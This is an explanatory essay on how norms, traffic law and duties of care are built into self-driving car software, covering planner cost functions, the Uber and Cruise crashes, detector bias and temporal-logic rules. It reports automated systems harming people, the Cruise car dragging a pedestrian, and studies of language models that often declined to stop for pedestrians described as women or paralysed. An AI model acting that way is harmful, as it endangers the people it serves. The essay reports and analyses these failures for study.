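# Encoding ethical constraints in self-driving car software, and the gap between machine perception and a human driver's judgement

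## How does a self-driving car decide what to do, and where can a norm enter?

A self-driving car uses sensors, computers and software, together called the automated driving system (ADS), to drive itself. Many times a second, the ADS plans the car's position and speed for the next few seconds. It matters to other road users how closely the car passes, whether it waits for them and whether it obeys the law. So its makers have to supply norms, or standards for how one ought to drive, in a form that a machine can apply.

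Those norms matter more when no person is there to correct the car. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3 the driver can attend to something else until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car needs no such driver but works only within set limits of place and conditions (one city, say, and no snow), and a Level 5 car would have no such limits. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that cars from Level 4 upwards operate without a human fallback. If a Level 2 car gets stuck behind a cyclist, the driver can overtake, but in a Level 4 car the software has to decide whether to do so.

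### A cyclist ahead

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car behind a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h on a two-way rural road. The speed limit is 30 km/h, the lanes are 3.5 metres wide with a solid line between them, and nothing is coming the other way. The paper adapts the scene from a real drive in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road while a human driver ahead overtook illegally.

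Under the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, part of the official British guide for road users, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and should wait behind if they can't. If the cyclist is half a metre from the kerb, the bicycle takes up 0.7 metres and the car is 1.9 metres wide, passing with that gap requires 4.6 metres. The lane is only 3.5 metres wide, so the car would have to cross the line by more than a metre.

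Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, divides the traditional "modular" design into five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Sensing supplies raw measurements. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures speed, but these measurements don't yet identify a cyclist. Perception turns them into a description of the scene, typically a list of objects, each with a label, a box around it, a position and a speed. Here the list might include "cyclist, 20 metres ahead, 5 km/h", along with the edges of the lane and a solid line. Kapse warns that a box and a label leave out context that later stages could have used. For example, later stages may not receive the information that the rider is a wobbling child or is looking back over one shoulder.

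Prediction takes the list and estimates where each road user will be over the next several seconds. The planner uses those forecasts to pick a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point along it. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Each stage works from the previous stage's output, so errors carry forward. If perception mistakes the solid line for a broken one, the planner will treat a forbidden pass as an ordinary one, and the controller will carry it out accurately.

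### How the planner chooses

A planner of this kind compares many candidate trajectories, and its designers can steer the comparison in two ways. They can impose a hard constraint, a condition that a trajectory must meet to be considered at all, such as "never touch another object". Or they can write a cost function, a formula that scores each trajectory so that the planner can pick the one with the lowest score. In another paper on the cyclist scene, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, used a cost function with four terms. In plain words it reads:

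*J* = *w*₁ × length + *w*₂ × jerkiness + *w*₃ × closeness to obstacles + *w*₄ × rule-breaking

*J* is the total cost. Each term measures how badly a trajectory does on one count, and each weight *w* sets how much that count matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying behind the cyclist scores 1 for length, 2 for jerkiness, 5 for closeness and 0 for rule-breaking, while overtaking across the line scores 2, 3, 1 and 1. If the first three weights are 1, *J* is 8 for staying behind and 6 + *w*₄ for overtaking. The car overtakes if *w*₄ is 1 and waits if it is 10. No line of the software forbids or permits the pass, so the decision depends on whether someone set *w*₄ above or below 2.

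Suryana and colleagues normally gave forbidden areas so large a weight that the planner treated them much like solid obstacles. The simulated car then trailed the cyclist, stopping and starting, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. They then added a supervisor, a program that rated from 0 to 1 how well the car was serving a road policymaker, the cyclist and the car's own driver. Whenever a rating fell below 0.7, the planner searched again and could give the forbidden lane a lower weight. The driver's rating, which measured lost time, fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds. This triggered the manoeuvre, and the car crossed the line, passed the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that a threshold of this sort does not capture how a human driver judges oncoming traffic or the view over a hill.

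A designer could forbid the crossing instead. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys both treatments, including a system that disables overtaking as soon as it detects a no-passing zone. No amount of delay can outweigh a hard constraint, but the constraint also keeps the car behind the bicycle for as long as the line stays solid, which may be stricter than the law. Rule 129 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* allows a British driver to cross a solid white line, if necessary and provided the road is clear, to overtake a pedal cycle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. The simulated cyclist is well under that speed. A programmer can write the exception into the constraint, but the car's perception system must then establish that the vehicle ahead is a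 pedal cycle, that it is travelling slowly enough, and that the road is clear. Designers can also rank their rules in a "rulebook", so that a higher rule overrides a lower one. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), the choice of ranking determined whether the planned path crossed a lane boundary to give a stationary vehicle more room.

### One network instead of five stages

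Constraints and cost weights suit a system whose parts exchange information a person can read, but end-to-end design removes much of that information. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a single neural network that takes in camera images, and in some versions radar, laser or sound data, and outputs either steering and acceleration or a trajectory for a controller to follow. Developers first train the network to copy recorded human driving (imitation learning), then refine it with rewards for safe and smooth behaviour, partly in simulation. Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software to this design in 2024 with version 12, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules with the network.

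In such a network, no line of code contains the rule about the solid line. If the car waits behind the cyclist, it does so because of a vast set of numbers that training adjusted. An engineer who wants it to wait longer has to change the examples or the rewards and train the network again. Kapse notes that when the car makes a bad decision, the cause is hard to trace. Tesla had reasons to accept this drawback. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who said that explicit modules were easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

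The contrast is less sharp in practice. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes a way of training a system, not its layout. Engineers can keep separate modules and still use errors in the final driving decision to adjust all of them together.

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and a reported target of 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large learned components in its driving software. The first quickly fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features. The second, an image-and-language model, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. The third, a "world decoder", uses the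 output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Along with learned codes that no human can read, the components pass each other explicit objects and road features, which let a separate validation layer inspect each proposed trajectory.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that layer is needed because a pure end-to-end system could fail in ways nobody can explain. The layer checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws. It is itself an AI system, though, and neither of the company's posts says which laws it checks or how it handles exceptions like the one for slow cyclists.

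Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat. The cars use only cameras, and the end-to-end network does all the perception and planning. Staff can monitor the cars remotely and intervene. Understanding AI suggests that both camps probably exaggerate their differences, and notes that Wayve, a startup that also advertises a single network, shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram.

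### Law, margins and exposure to harm

Whatever the design, the norms that people want in it come in three kinds, and the cyclist scene involves all of them.

Traffic law covers the solid line and the speed limit. A public authority writes it, and breaking it can bring a penalty. Safety margins are the distances, times and speeds that keep an ordinary mistake from ending in a crash, such as the 1.5 metres beside a bicycle and the two-second gap behind the vehicle in front. Official guidance supplies some margins and engineers choose others. Ethical principles concern who may be exposed to harm, how much, and for whose benefit. A car that swings wide to pass a cyclist moves some of the danger from the cyclist to anyone who might come round the bend. If it squeezes past inside its own lane, its passenger saves time and the cyclist bears the risk.

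A car can satisfy one kind of norm and do badly on another. When the simulated car trailed the bicycle for 35 seconds, it kept perfectly to its lane and the policymaker's rating stayed high, but the cyclist's rating declined because the car was close behind.

There are at least seven places in the system where people can put a norm, on purpose or by default.

| Place | What someone decides there | On the road behind the cyclist |
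|---|---|---|
| Object categories | Which things the software can tell apart | Software that lumps bicycles with mopeds cannot apply an exception for bicycles |
| Predictions | How much unlikely behaviour to allow for | Whether to reckon with a swerve around a drain cover |
| Hard constraints | What the car may never do | Whether the solid line is an absolute barrier |
| Cost weights | What the car may trade for what | How many seconds of delay equal half a metre of clearance |
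| Training data and rewards | Whose driving counts as good | Whether recordings of close passes stay in the data |
| Separate checker | Which proposed trajectories to refuse | Whether to block any pass closer than 1.5 metres |
| Remote staff | When the car asks for help, and what staff may approve | Whether someone at a desk may approve crossing the line |

A norm's effect depends on where it enters the system. A missing object category affects every later stage, while a checker can only reject what the planner proposes. In a pure end-to-end system, the first four places offer few ways to set a norm, so the makers have to rely on data, rewards, checkers and people. Rewards can encode somebody's idea of good driving even though nobody wrote it as a rule of the road. Waymo, for example, uses a model it calls the Critic to flag undesirable driving, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable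 braking, and feeds the results back into training.

### Why speed and clearance are already ethical choices

Most driving involves no choice as stark as the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit, though public discussion of ethics and self-driving cars has focused on it. Elluswamy speaks instead of "mini-trolley problems". Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives the example of whether to enter an empty oncoming lane for a moment.

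Setting a speed involves a similar choice. A car approaching a crossing with a poor view can slow down, which slightly delays the people in it and behind it, or keep going, which puts the risk on a pedestrian nobody has seen yet. At 30 km/h the car has more than twice the kinetic energy it has at 20 km/h. Speed can also do harm without a crash. According to the Highway Code, inappropriate speed intimidates people and deters them from walking, cycling or riding horses.

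Scoring a car's possible trajectories builds in somebody's priorities, intentionally or not, even when every party gets equal weight. Suryana and colleagues scored four trajectories for a car behind a cyclist: three passes with small, medium and large gaps, and one that stayed behind. They gave the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist equal weight. The pass with the smallest gap scored highest, and staying behind scored lowest. One likely reason is that the policymaker's score fell as the car moved further over the line, so giving the cyclist more room counted as worse compliance. Small changes in the weights were enough to make a different trajectory score highest. The researchers chose the scoring curves themselves, for one car and one bicycle, so the result is no guide to how a car should pass.

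Human drivers also make such trade-offs, but one at a time. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, observe that automated vehicles have to encode them systematically, across all vehicles. A bad habit that one driver might have, such as leaving slightly too little clearance, would be repeated by some 4,000 cars if it were in Waymo's software.

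The 18 experts interviewed consistently put safety first but disagreed about whether a car should always obey traffic law. Several treated compliance as a strict moral baseline. One, an American safety consultant, thought a car should depart from the posted speed limit to match surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would be riskier. The consultant also thought the car should obey the rules at roundabouts, even where local drivers routinely ignore them. An engineer who accepted this view would still have to decide how large the speed difference must be before the car may depart from the limit.

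## How does what the car perceives differ from what a driver perceives?

A rule about keeping up with surrounding traffic is easy to apply in one respect, because radar measures the speed of other vehicles directly. Many other driving norms depend on facts that no sensor measures, such as whether a person on the kerb wants to cross or whether something odd is happening ahead. Human drivers often notice such things without trying. Software has to infer them from measurements, and when it fails to, even a carefully written norm that depends on them has no effect.

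### What each one picks up

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a pedestrian detector attaches a confidence score to each box it draws around a person. The score measures how closely that part of the image matches what the detector has learned to call a pedestrian, and engineers choose a cut-off below which the software discards detections. If a dark shape by the kerb scores 0.4, the planner receives a pedestrian when the cut-off is 0.3 but nothing when it is 0.5. Lowering the cut-off makes the car miss fewer people but brake for more bin bags, so even this setting involves a judgement about harm. Tracking software then links the detections over time to give each object a heading and a speed.

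A single label doesn't show how uncertain the software was. Manas and colleagues describe a remedy, conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of one. Engineers choose how often the set must contain the right label, such as 95% of the time, and the method makes the sets large enough to guarantee that rate. An ambiguous shape might be labelled "pedestrian or cyclist", and a planner could then leave room for either. One refinement compares what the object is, where it is and what it is doing, and drops combinations that make no sense. On recorded driving scenes, this shrank the sets by up to 80% while keeping the guarantee.

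Human drivers don't work from a list of everything around them. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reviewed the research on drivers' reactions for a crash investigation that Cruise (2024), General Motors' driverless taxi company, filed with a California regulator. In the usual account, a driver notices something, identifies it, decides what to do and acts. Most drivers respond within about 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead, but need roughly 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. Expectation accounts for much of the difference, since drivers spot expected hazards from farther away. They also distinguish a potential hazard, such as a man standing at the kerb, from an actual one, such as the same man stepping off it.

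Drivers also read the people around them. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians who smiled, and in which eye contact made male drivers more likely to yield. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan calls driving a social behaviour and recalls meeting a police car that was zigzagging across a freeway to slow the traffic. Hogan had never heard of the practice but stayed behind the police car anyway, as common sense suggested. A detection box labelled "pedestrian, 0.97" or "vehicle, 0.99" doesn't include these social cues, even when the camera image shows the smile or the flashing lights.

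### What the machine does better

A driver's two eyes face the same way, and windscreen pillars and headlight glare can obstruct the view. The test cars that Uber ran in 2018 had eleven cameras and eight radars covering every direction, and a roof-mounted lidar. The lidar had a range of over 100 metres, and the radars reached up to 180 metres ahead. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects human eyes. A computer also can't be distracted by a phone, as a driver can.

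An Uber self-driving car with all these advantages, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car approached from her right at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US government's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane. An attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact and about 74 metres away. On those figures, the car detected her 1.7 seconds earlier than such a driver would have. The employee was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of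 the last six seconds, so she had no chance to notice Herzberg at that point.

### Fixed categories

The investigators' record of what the software made of Herzberg runs as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
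| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

All this time she was walking across the road from left to right. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the main findings, explains why the software never detected this. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It could assign a goal to objects in the first three categories, and for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it predicted that they would stay where they were.

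Herzberg's earlier positions could have corrected these guesses, since an object that keeps shifting to the right is probably moving right. But whenever the software changed her category, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object with no measurable motion. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software still assigned her the goal of travelling along the road.

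At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car's planning software generated a path around Herzberg on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. They had also ruled out hard braking when it could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. In effect, they relied on the employee behind the wheel because they doubted the car's perception. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

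A driver who glimpsed a shape in the road could have slowed down without first identifying it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

### Intention and common knowledge

A driver who saw Herzberg pushing a bicycle across the road would have assumed she was trying to reach the other side. Uber's software did not assign that goal to people away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross there, but only from observed speed and only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

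Uber's staff knew that people crossed in such places. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its test drivers had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered the possibility. The central reservation also had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Uber's detailed map recorded kerbs, lane markings, signs and buildings, but a list of physical features doesn't show where people will be tempted to walk.

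Uber then changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its category changed, and to allow it to predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. When the company replayed the sensor data through a later version, it reported that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. This was Uber's own test, on a crash its engineers had already studied, and the new version included other changes. Still, the result suggests that the sensors had gathered enough information and that the fault was in how the software used it.

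Intention is hard to deal with, partly because nobody can observe it. When Yoldas and colleagues needed pictures of people who meant to cross, they looked for pedestrians close to the car and checked whether each one stepped out in the next frame. This method is sensible, but it equates wanting to cross with crossing. It excludes a person who waits at the kerb because no car will stop, even though she is the person a duty to give way is supposed to help.

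### Relevance and hidden areas

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise self-driving car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. Both set off when the light turned green. A pedestrian walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. At first, the Cruise software perceived her well. It had detected her, classified her correctly and tracked her for half a minute. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

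About two seconds before the Nissan struck the pedestrian, the software's forecasts of their paths had become consistent with a collision. But the software compared each forecast with the Cruise car's path, not with the other forecast. According to Exponent's analysis in the Cruise filing, the planning software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian.

Exponent thought that some human drivers would have seen the collision coming or braked when it happened, while others would have missed it because of glare, the windscreen pillar or surprise. It concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the car in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and points out that it had several warnings: a pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane, a vehicle heading towards her, and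 then the impact, a few feet away and in view of a camera.

Exponent's own figures partly support Koopman. It calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in the lane, would have avoided hitting her. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so a car that braked in response to that collision would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent nevertheless wrote that reacting to the Nissan's collision might not have been enough, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

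Researchers have tried to represent such relations between other road users with scene graphs, which Manas and colleagues survey. In these networks, each road user is a point and each link records a relation, such as one vehicle being in front of another. One system built on scene graphs was 14.7% more accurate at understanding traffic scenes than an older type of neural network. In principle, a planner could extract "vehicle approaching stationary pedestrian" from such a graph, but it would still have to be programmed or trained to treat this as a warning.

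The Cruise car's behaviour after the impact was worse, and no reasonable driver would have done the same. Its response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software determined from tracking data recorded just before contact. By then the pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

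After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, the software was designed to pull over into the outermost lane, clear of traffic. Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for a better place to stop. After being stationary for about a twentieth of a second, the car drove forward with the pedestrian underneath, travelling some 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

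The car stopped only because her body was resisting the wheels. The software registered that one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', treated this as a fault in the car and brought it to a halt. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car dragged her because the software had her location wrong, not because it failed to label her a pedestrian, since the collision software handled every object smaller than a vehicle as if it were a person.

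Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. It did find that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. The experience of Cruise's remote staff supports this. They connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over, and Koopman quotes one account of what they could make out from its video and sound: "You could see and hear the bumps".

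People assume that someone who disappears under the bonnet is still there. Koopman writes that the car behaved as though it had forgotten her, and argues that it should have needed a human's permission to move again. Cruise staff had described the demand that software keep track of a person in such a crash as an "insane hypothetical". In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wrote in its closing summary that the defect could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path.

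The car needs a different sort of inference for hidden areas farther away. A driver passing a parked van may slow down in case a child is behind it. Manas and colleagues describe a method that infers what the sensors have missed from its surroundings, using a database of what tends to occur together in traffic scenes. In tests on real driving data, its best guess at the missing item was right 87% of the time. However, each test had a missing item to identify, whereas most parked vans have nobody behind them. A car that allows for a possible child will therefore often have to slow down when nobody is there, and someone has to decide how much it should slow.

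### Whom do detectors miss?

A car can also perceive some groups of people less reliably than others. A norm such as "give way to pedestrians" then protects those groups less, even though its wording doesn't single out any group.

Li and colleagues ran eight widely studied pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as male or female and as child or adult, which produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels. One of the collections already included 3,513 labels for lighter or darker skin. The researchers compared the share of each group that the detectors missed.

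The share of children the detectors missed was 20.14% higher than the share of adults, averaged over the collections. The overall gap was 1.19% between men and women and 0.44% between people with lighter and darker skin, and the researchers considered neither large. At night, however, the detectors missed a higher proportion of women than of men. Brighter scenes could improve both accuracy and fairness, so engineers don't always have to sacrifice one for the other.

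The small gap for skin tone is only partly reassuring, because all the skin-tone labels come from the one American collection. The European images contained so few dark-skinned people that the researchers did not try to label them by skin tone, so nobody can use those images to test whether a detector fails dark-skinned people. An earlier study of skin tone was similarly narrow, using two general-purpose detectors and a single collection.

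The study also left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall in the image or substantially hidden behind other objects, because the labellers could not judge them reliably. Distant and half-hidden people are among the hardest to detect, and a child between parked cars is both small and half hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) has since analysed how a pedestrian's pose and any obstruction affect the fairness of detection.

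These figures are not crash rates. They come from research models working on single camera images, whereas a driverless car may also have lidar and radar, and it captures new images a fraction of a second later. A car can also brake for an object it has not identified. The Cruise car braked, but too late, for "occupied space" that it could no longer identify. But if the software registers a child only as an unknown obstacle, it will not make the extra allowance a driver would for the chance that a child may run.

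### What have newer models improved?

The biggest change since Tempe is that software no longer has to choose from a short list of categories. Vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words, can describe a scene much as a passenger would. Yoldas and colleagues used one, Qwen3-VL, to write short accounts of more than 3,000 street scenes, focusing on how the pedestrian was moving and trying to cross. They checked the texts by hand, mainly to remove unrequested remarks about gender. Waymo's driving software also has an image-and-language component for rare scenes.

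*VLM-VPI* (2026) uses a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to interpret the camera images. A second model uses this interpretation and measurements of movement to infer whether the pedestrian will yield to the car. Unlike Uber's 2018 software, which had no category for children, the system also estimates whether the pedestrian is a child, an adult or a senior, and the car brakes more cautiously for the groups at greater risk. A driver who sees a seven-year-old at the kerb does something similar.

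Recognising a pedestrian's intention doesn't guarantee a suitable response, as one of the tests by Yoldas and colleagues showed. They asked several vision-language models whether the pedestrian in an image intended to cross, and whether the car had to stop for the person to cross safely. When a model answered yes to both, they asked it separately whether the car should stop. Qwen3-VL typically answered yes in only about 30% of these cases, and LLaVA-NeXT in about 1%.

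The same researchers tested whether a pedestrian's traits changed the decision to stop, using 3,157 written scenes in which someone was about to cross and changing only the description of that person. Qwen-3, a text model, stopped 92% of the time when the text gave no gender, but 61% of the time for a woman and only 10% of the time for a person described as paralysed. Other models varied much less. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of pedestrians described as paralysed and at least 99.6% of those with any other disability description. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and some of its differences between descriptions were as small as half a percentage point.

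Most of these were small models of the kind that might fit in a car, with no special training for driving, and GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026. We can therefore infer little from the results about any car in service. The results do show a problem with relying on models that learned common sense from people, because people's common sense includes their prejudices. In American studies that Yoldas and colleagues cite, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for a driver to yield.

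Self-driving cars also still lack consistent common sense about unusual situations. Hogan thinks Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions, but in November 2026 the company issued a recall partly because the cars struggled with people directing traffic by hand.

### Must a car see as a person does?

A common argument is that a car needs only to respond to the same facts as a human driver, however it detects them. On this view, the Tempe and San Francisco cases don't show that a car should perceive the road as a human does.

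There is good evidence that a car can avoid a pedestrian without understanding why she is in the road. The Volvo that killed Herzberg had a factory-fitted automatic braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, partly because Uber's own radars might interfere with it. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The system needed no information about her reasons for crossing, and it avoided her in 17 of the simulations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Human perception is also a questionable model, since drivers can be blinded by glare, react slowly and treat pedestrians differently by race, which a car does not need to detect.

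The phrase "the same facts" is a problem because somebody has to know which facts they are. Cruise's engineers had provided for collisions at the front, the rear and either side, but not for a person who vanishes from the sensors because she is under the car. A human driver doesn't need that case on a list. The engineers might have added it only if they had thought of it, and people who call it an insane hypothetical are unlikely to think of it. Newer models may leave designers with fewer things to foresee, but the models' answers about stopping suggest that designers would still have to check what the models do with the facts.

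Some of the facts a car needs are about what people intend. A pedestrian who is waiting for the car to go first will signal this with a glance or a wave meant for a human driver. The car has to understand the signal, even if it doesn't see it as a driver would. So it seems right to judge the car by whether it responds properly and leave the method to the engineers, but meeting that standard takes much more perceptual information than a list of bounding boxes can supply.

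Even when the software perceives a situation correctly, people may disagree about what the law requires. Before the Nissan hit her, the San Francisco pedestrian spent 2.6 seconds in the Cruise car's lane. The software was tracking her, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care, and to reduce speed or take other action "as necessary" to safeguard the pedestrian. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with that rule. Cruise could have answered that slowing down was not necessary, since the prediction was correct.

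## Can traffic law and the duty of care be written as formulas?

The disagreement about the San Francisco car is over what "as necessary" means in California's rule. Lawyers can argue about what the phrase requires in a given case, but the car's planning software needs a test it can apply to numbers within a fraction of a second. Some researchers have tried to write such tests by translating existing traffic law into logic, one rule at a time. Others have started from the general duty of care and worked out what distances and reactions it would require.

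### Translating a stop sign

Ordinary logic can express a fact about one moment, such as "the car is standing still and the line is ahead". Traffic rules also concern order and duration, so researchers use temporal logic, which adds operators for time. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment from now on", and O ("once") means "at some moment up to now". The simplest version, linear temporal logic, can express the order of events but, as *TR2MTL* (2024) points out, not how long something lasts. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses linear temporal logic for German rules on dual carriageways. Metric temporal logic can also express duration, because each operator may carry a time interval. For example, G[0, 3 s] means "throughout the next three seconds".

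*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) describes four steps for turning legal text into formulas. Its motorway rules draw on the German road traffic regulations, court decisions, lawyers' advice and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries use as the basis for their own traffic law. A sequel on junctions, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff), includes a stop sign rule that is short enough to follow from start to finish.

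The first step is to collect the legal sources. The German text for the sign requires a driver to stop and give way, and another provision covers the line on the road. In the second step, the researchers restate the rule in plain language that a lawyer can check: before entering the junction, the car must stand still in front of the stop line for at least a set time. (They put giving way, and junctions with working traffic lights, into separate rules.) The third step turns each phrase into a test on measurements. The line is "just ahead" if it is less than 1 metre in front of the car. The car is "standing still" if its speed is within 0.1 m/s of zero. It is "passing the line" if the line is just ahead now and isn't at the next time step. In the fourth step they join these tests together, with ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "implies":

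G( passing the line ∧ at a stop sign ∧ ¬ working traffic light ⇒ O( G[0, 3 s]( line just ahead ∧ standing still ) ) )

Under this formula, the car may pass the line at a stop sign with no working traffic light only if it has already stood still for three seconds with the line just ahead.

A program can check this on any recorded or planned trajectory, but the precision has side effects. The sign's text doesn't specify how long to stop, so the researchers chose three seconds. A car that waits ten seconds two metres short of the line and then drives on violates the formula, because the line was never "just ahead" while it waited. The O operator has no time limit, so a stop at the previous junction would count at this one. The paper avoids this by assuming that each scene contains a single junction.

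Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* describes ensuring that a digital rule matches the intent of the original as an unresolved problem, and proposes automated checks. These checks can find contradictions and compare formal versions of a rule, but a person still has to read the statute and decide what it was for, which is why the plain-language step matters.

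### Measuring how badly a car breaks a rule

The stop-sign formula is either true or false, so a car that stops for 2.9 seconds fails it just as a car that never slows down does. Signal temporal logic, which works with measured quantities, can also return a number called robustness. This number is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if the car broke it, and its size shows by how much. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, uses robustness to measure how large a violation is.

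For the rule "always stay at least 40 metres behind the car in front", robustness over a period is the smallest value of (gap − 40) during that period. If the gap never falls below 46 metres, the result is +6. If it dips to 37 metres, the result is −3. For a rule with F, such as "stop at some point in the next ten seconds", the calculation uses the largest value instead of the smallest, since one good moment is enough. A planner can then choose the trajectory with the most margin or, if it can't avoid breaking the rule, the one that breaks it least. Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, fed such real-valued measures to a neural network, which predicted when drivers on a recorded motorway would break a rule.

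The number doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts, though. A car that is 3 metres too close for a tenth of a second gets the same −3 as one that stays 3 metres too close for a minute. A speed 3 km/h too high also gets −3, although it is not obvious that this is as bad as a gap 3 metres too short. Comparing the two requires choosing a scale, which involves the same kind of judgement as setting the weights in a cost function.

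### How human drivers scored

Maierhofer and colleagues tested more than 2,500 vehicles, each recorded for several seconds, against their motorway rules. Only 36.56% obeyed every rule tested. The most common violations were following too closely (62.92% kept a safe distance) and speed (77.92% complied). Nearly all drivers avoided overtaking on the wrong side and impeding traffic. The perfect scores for not reversing, not stopping and leaving a lane for emergency vehicles mean little, because no situations arose that would test those rules.

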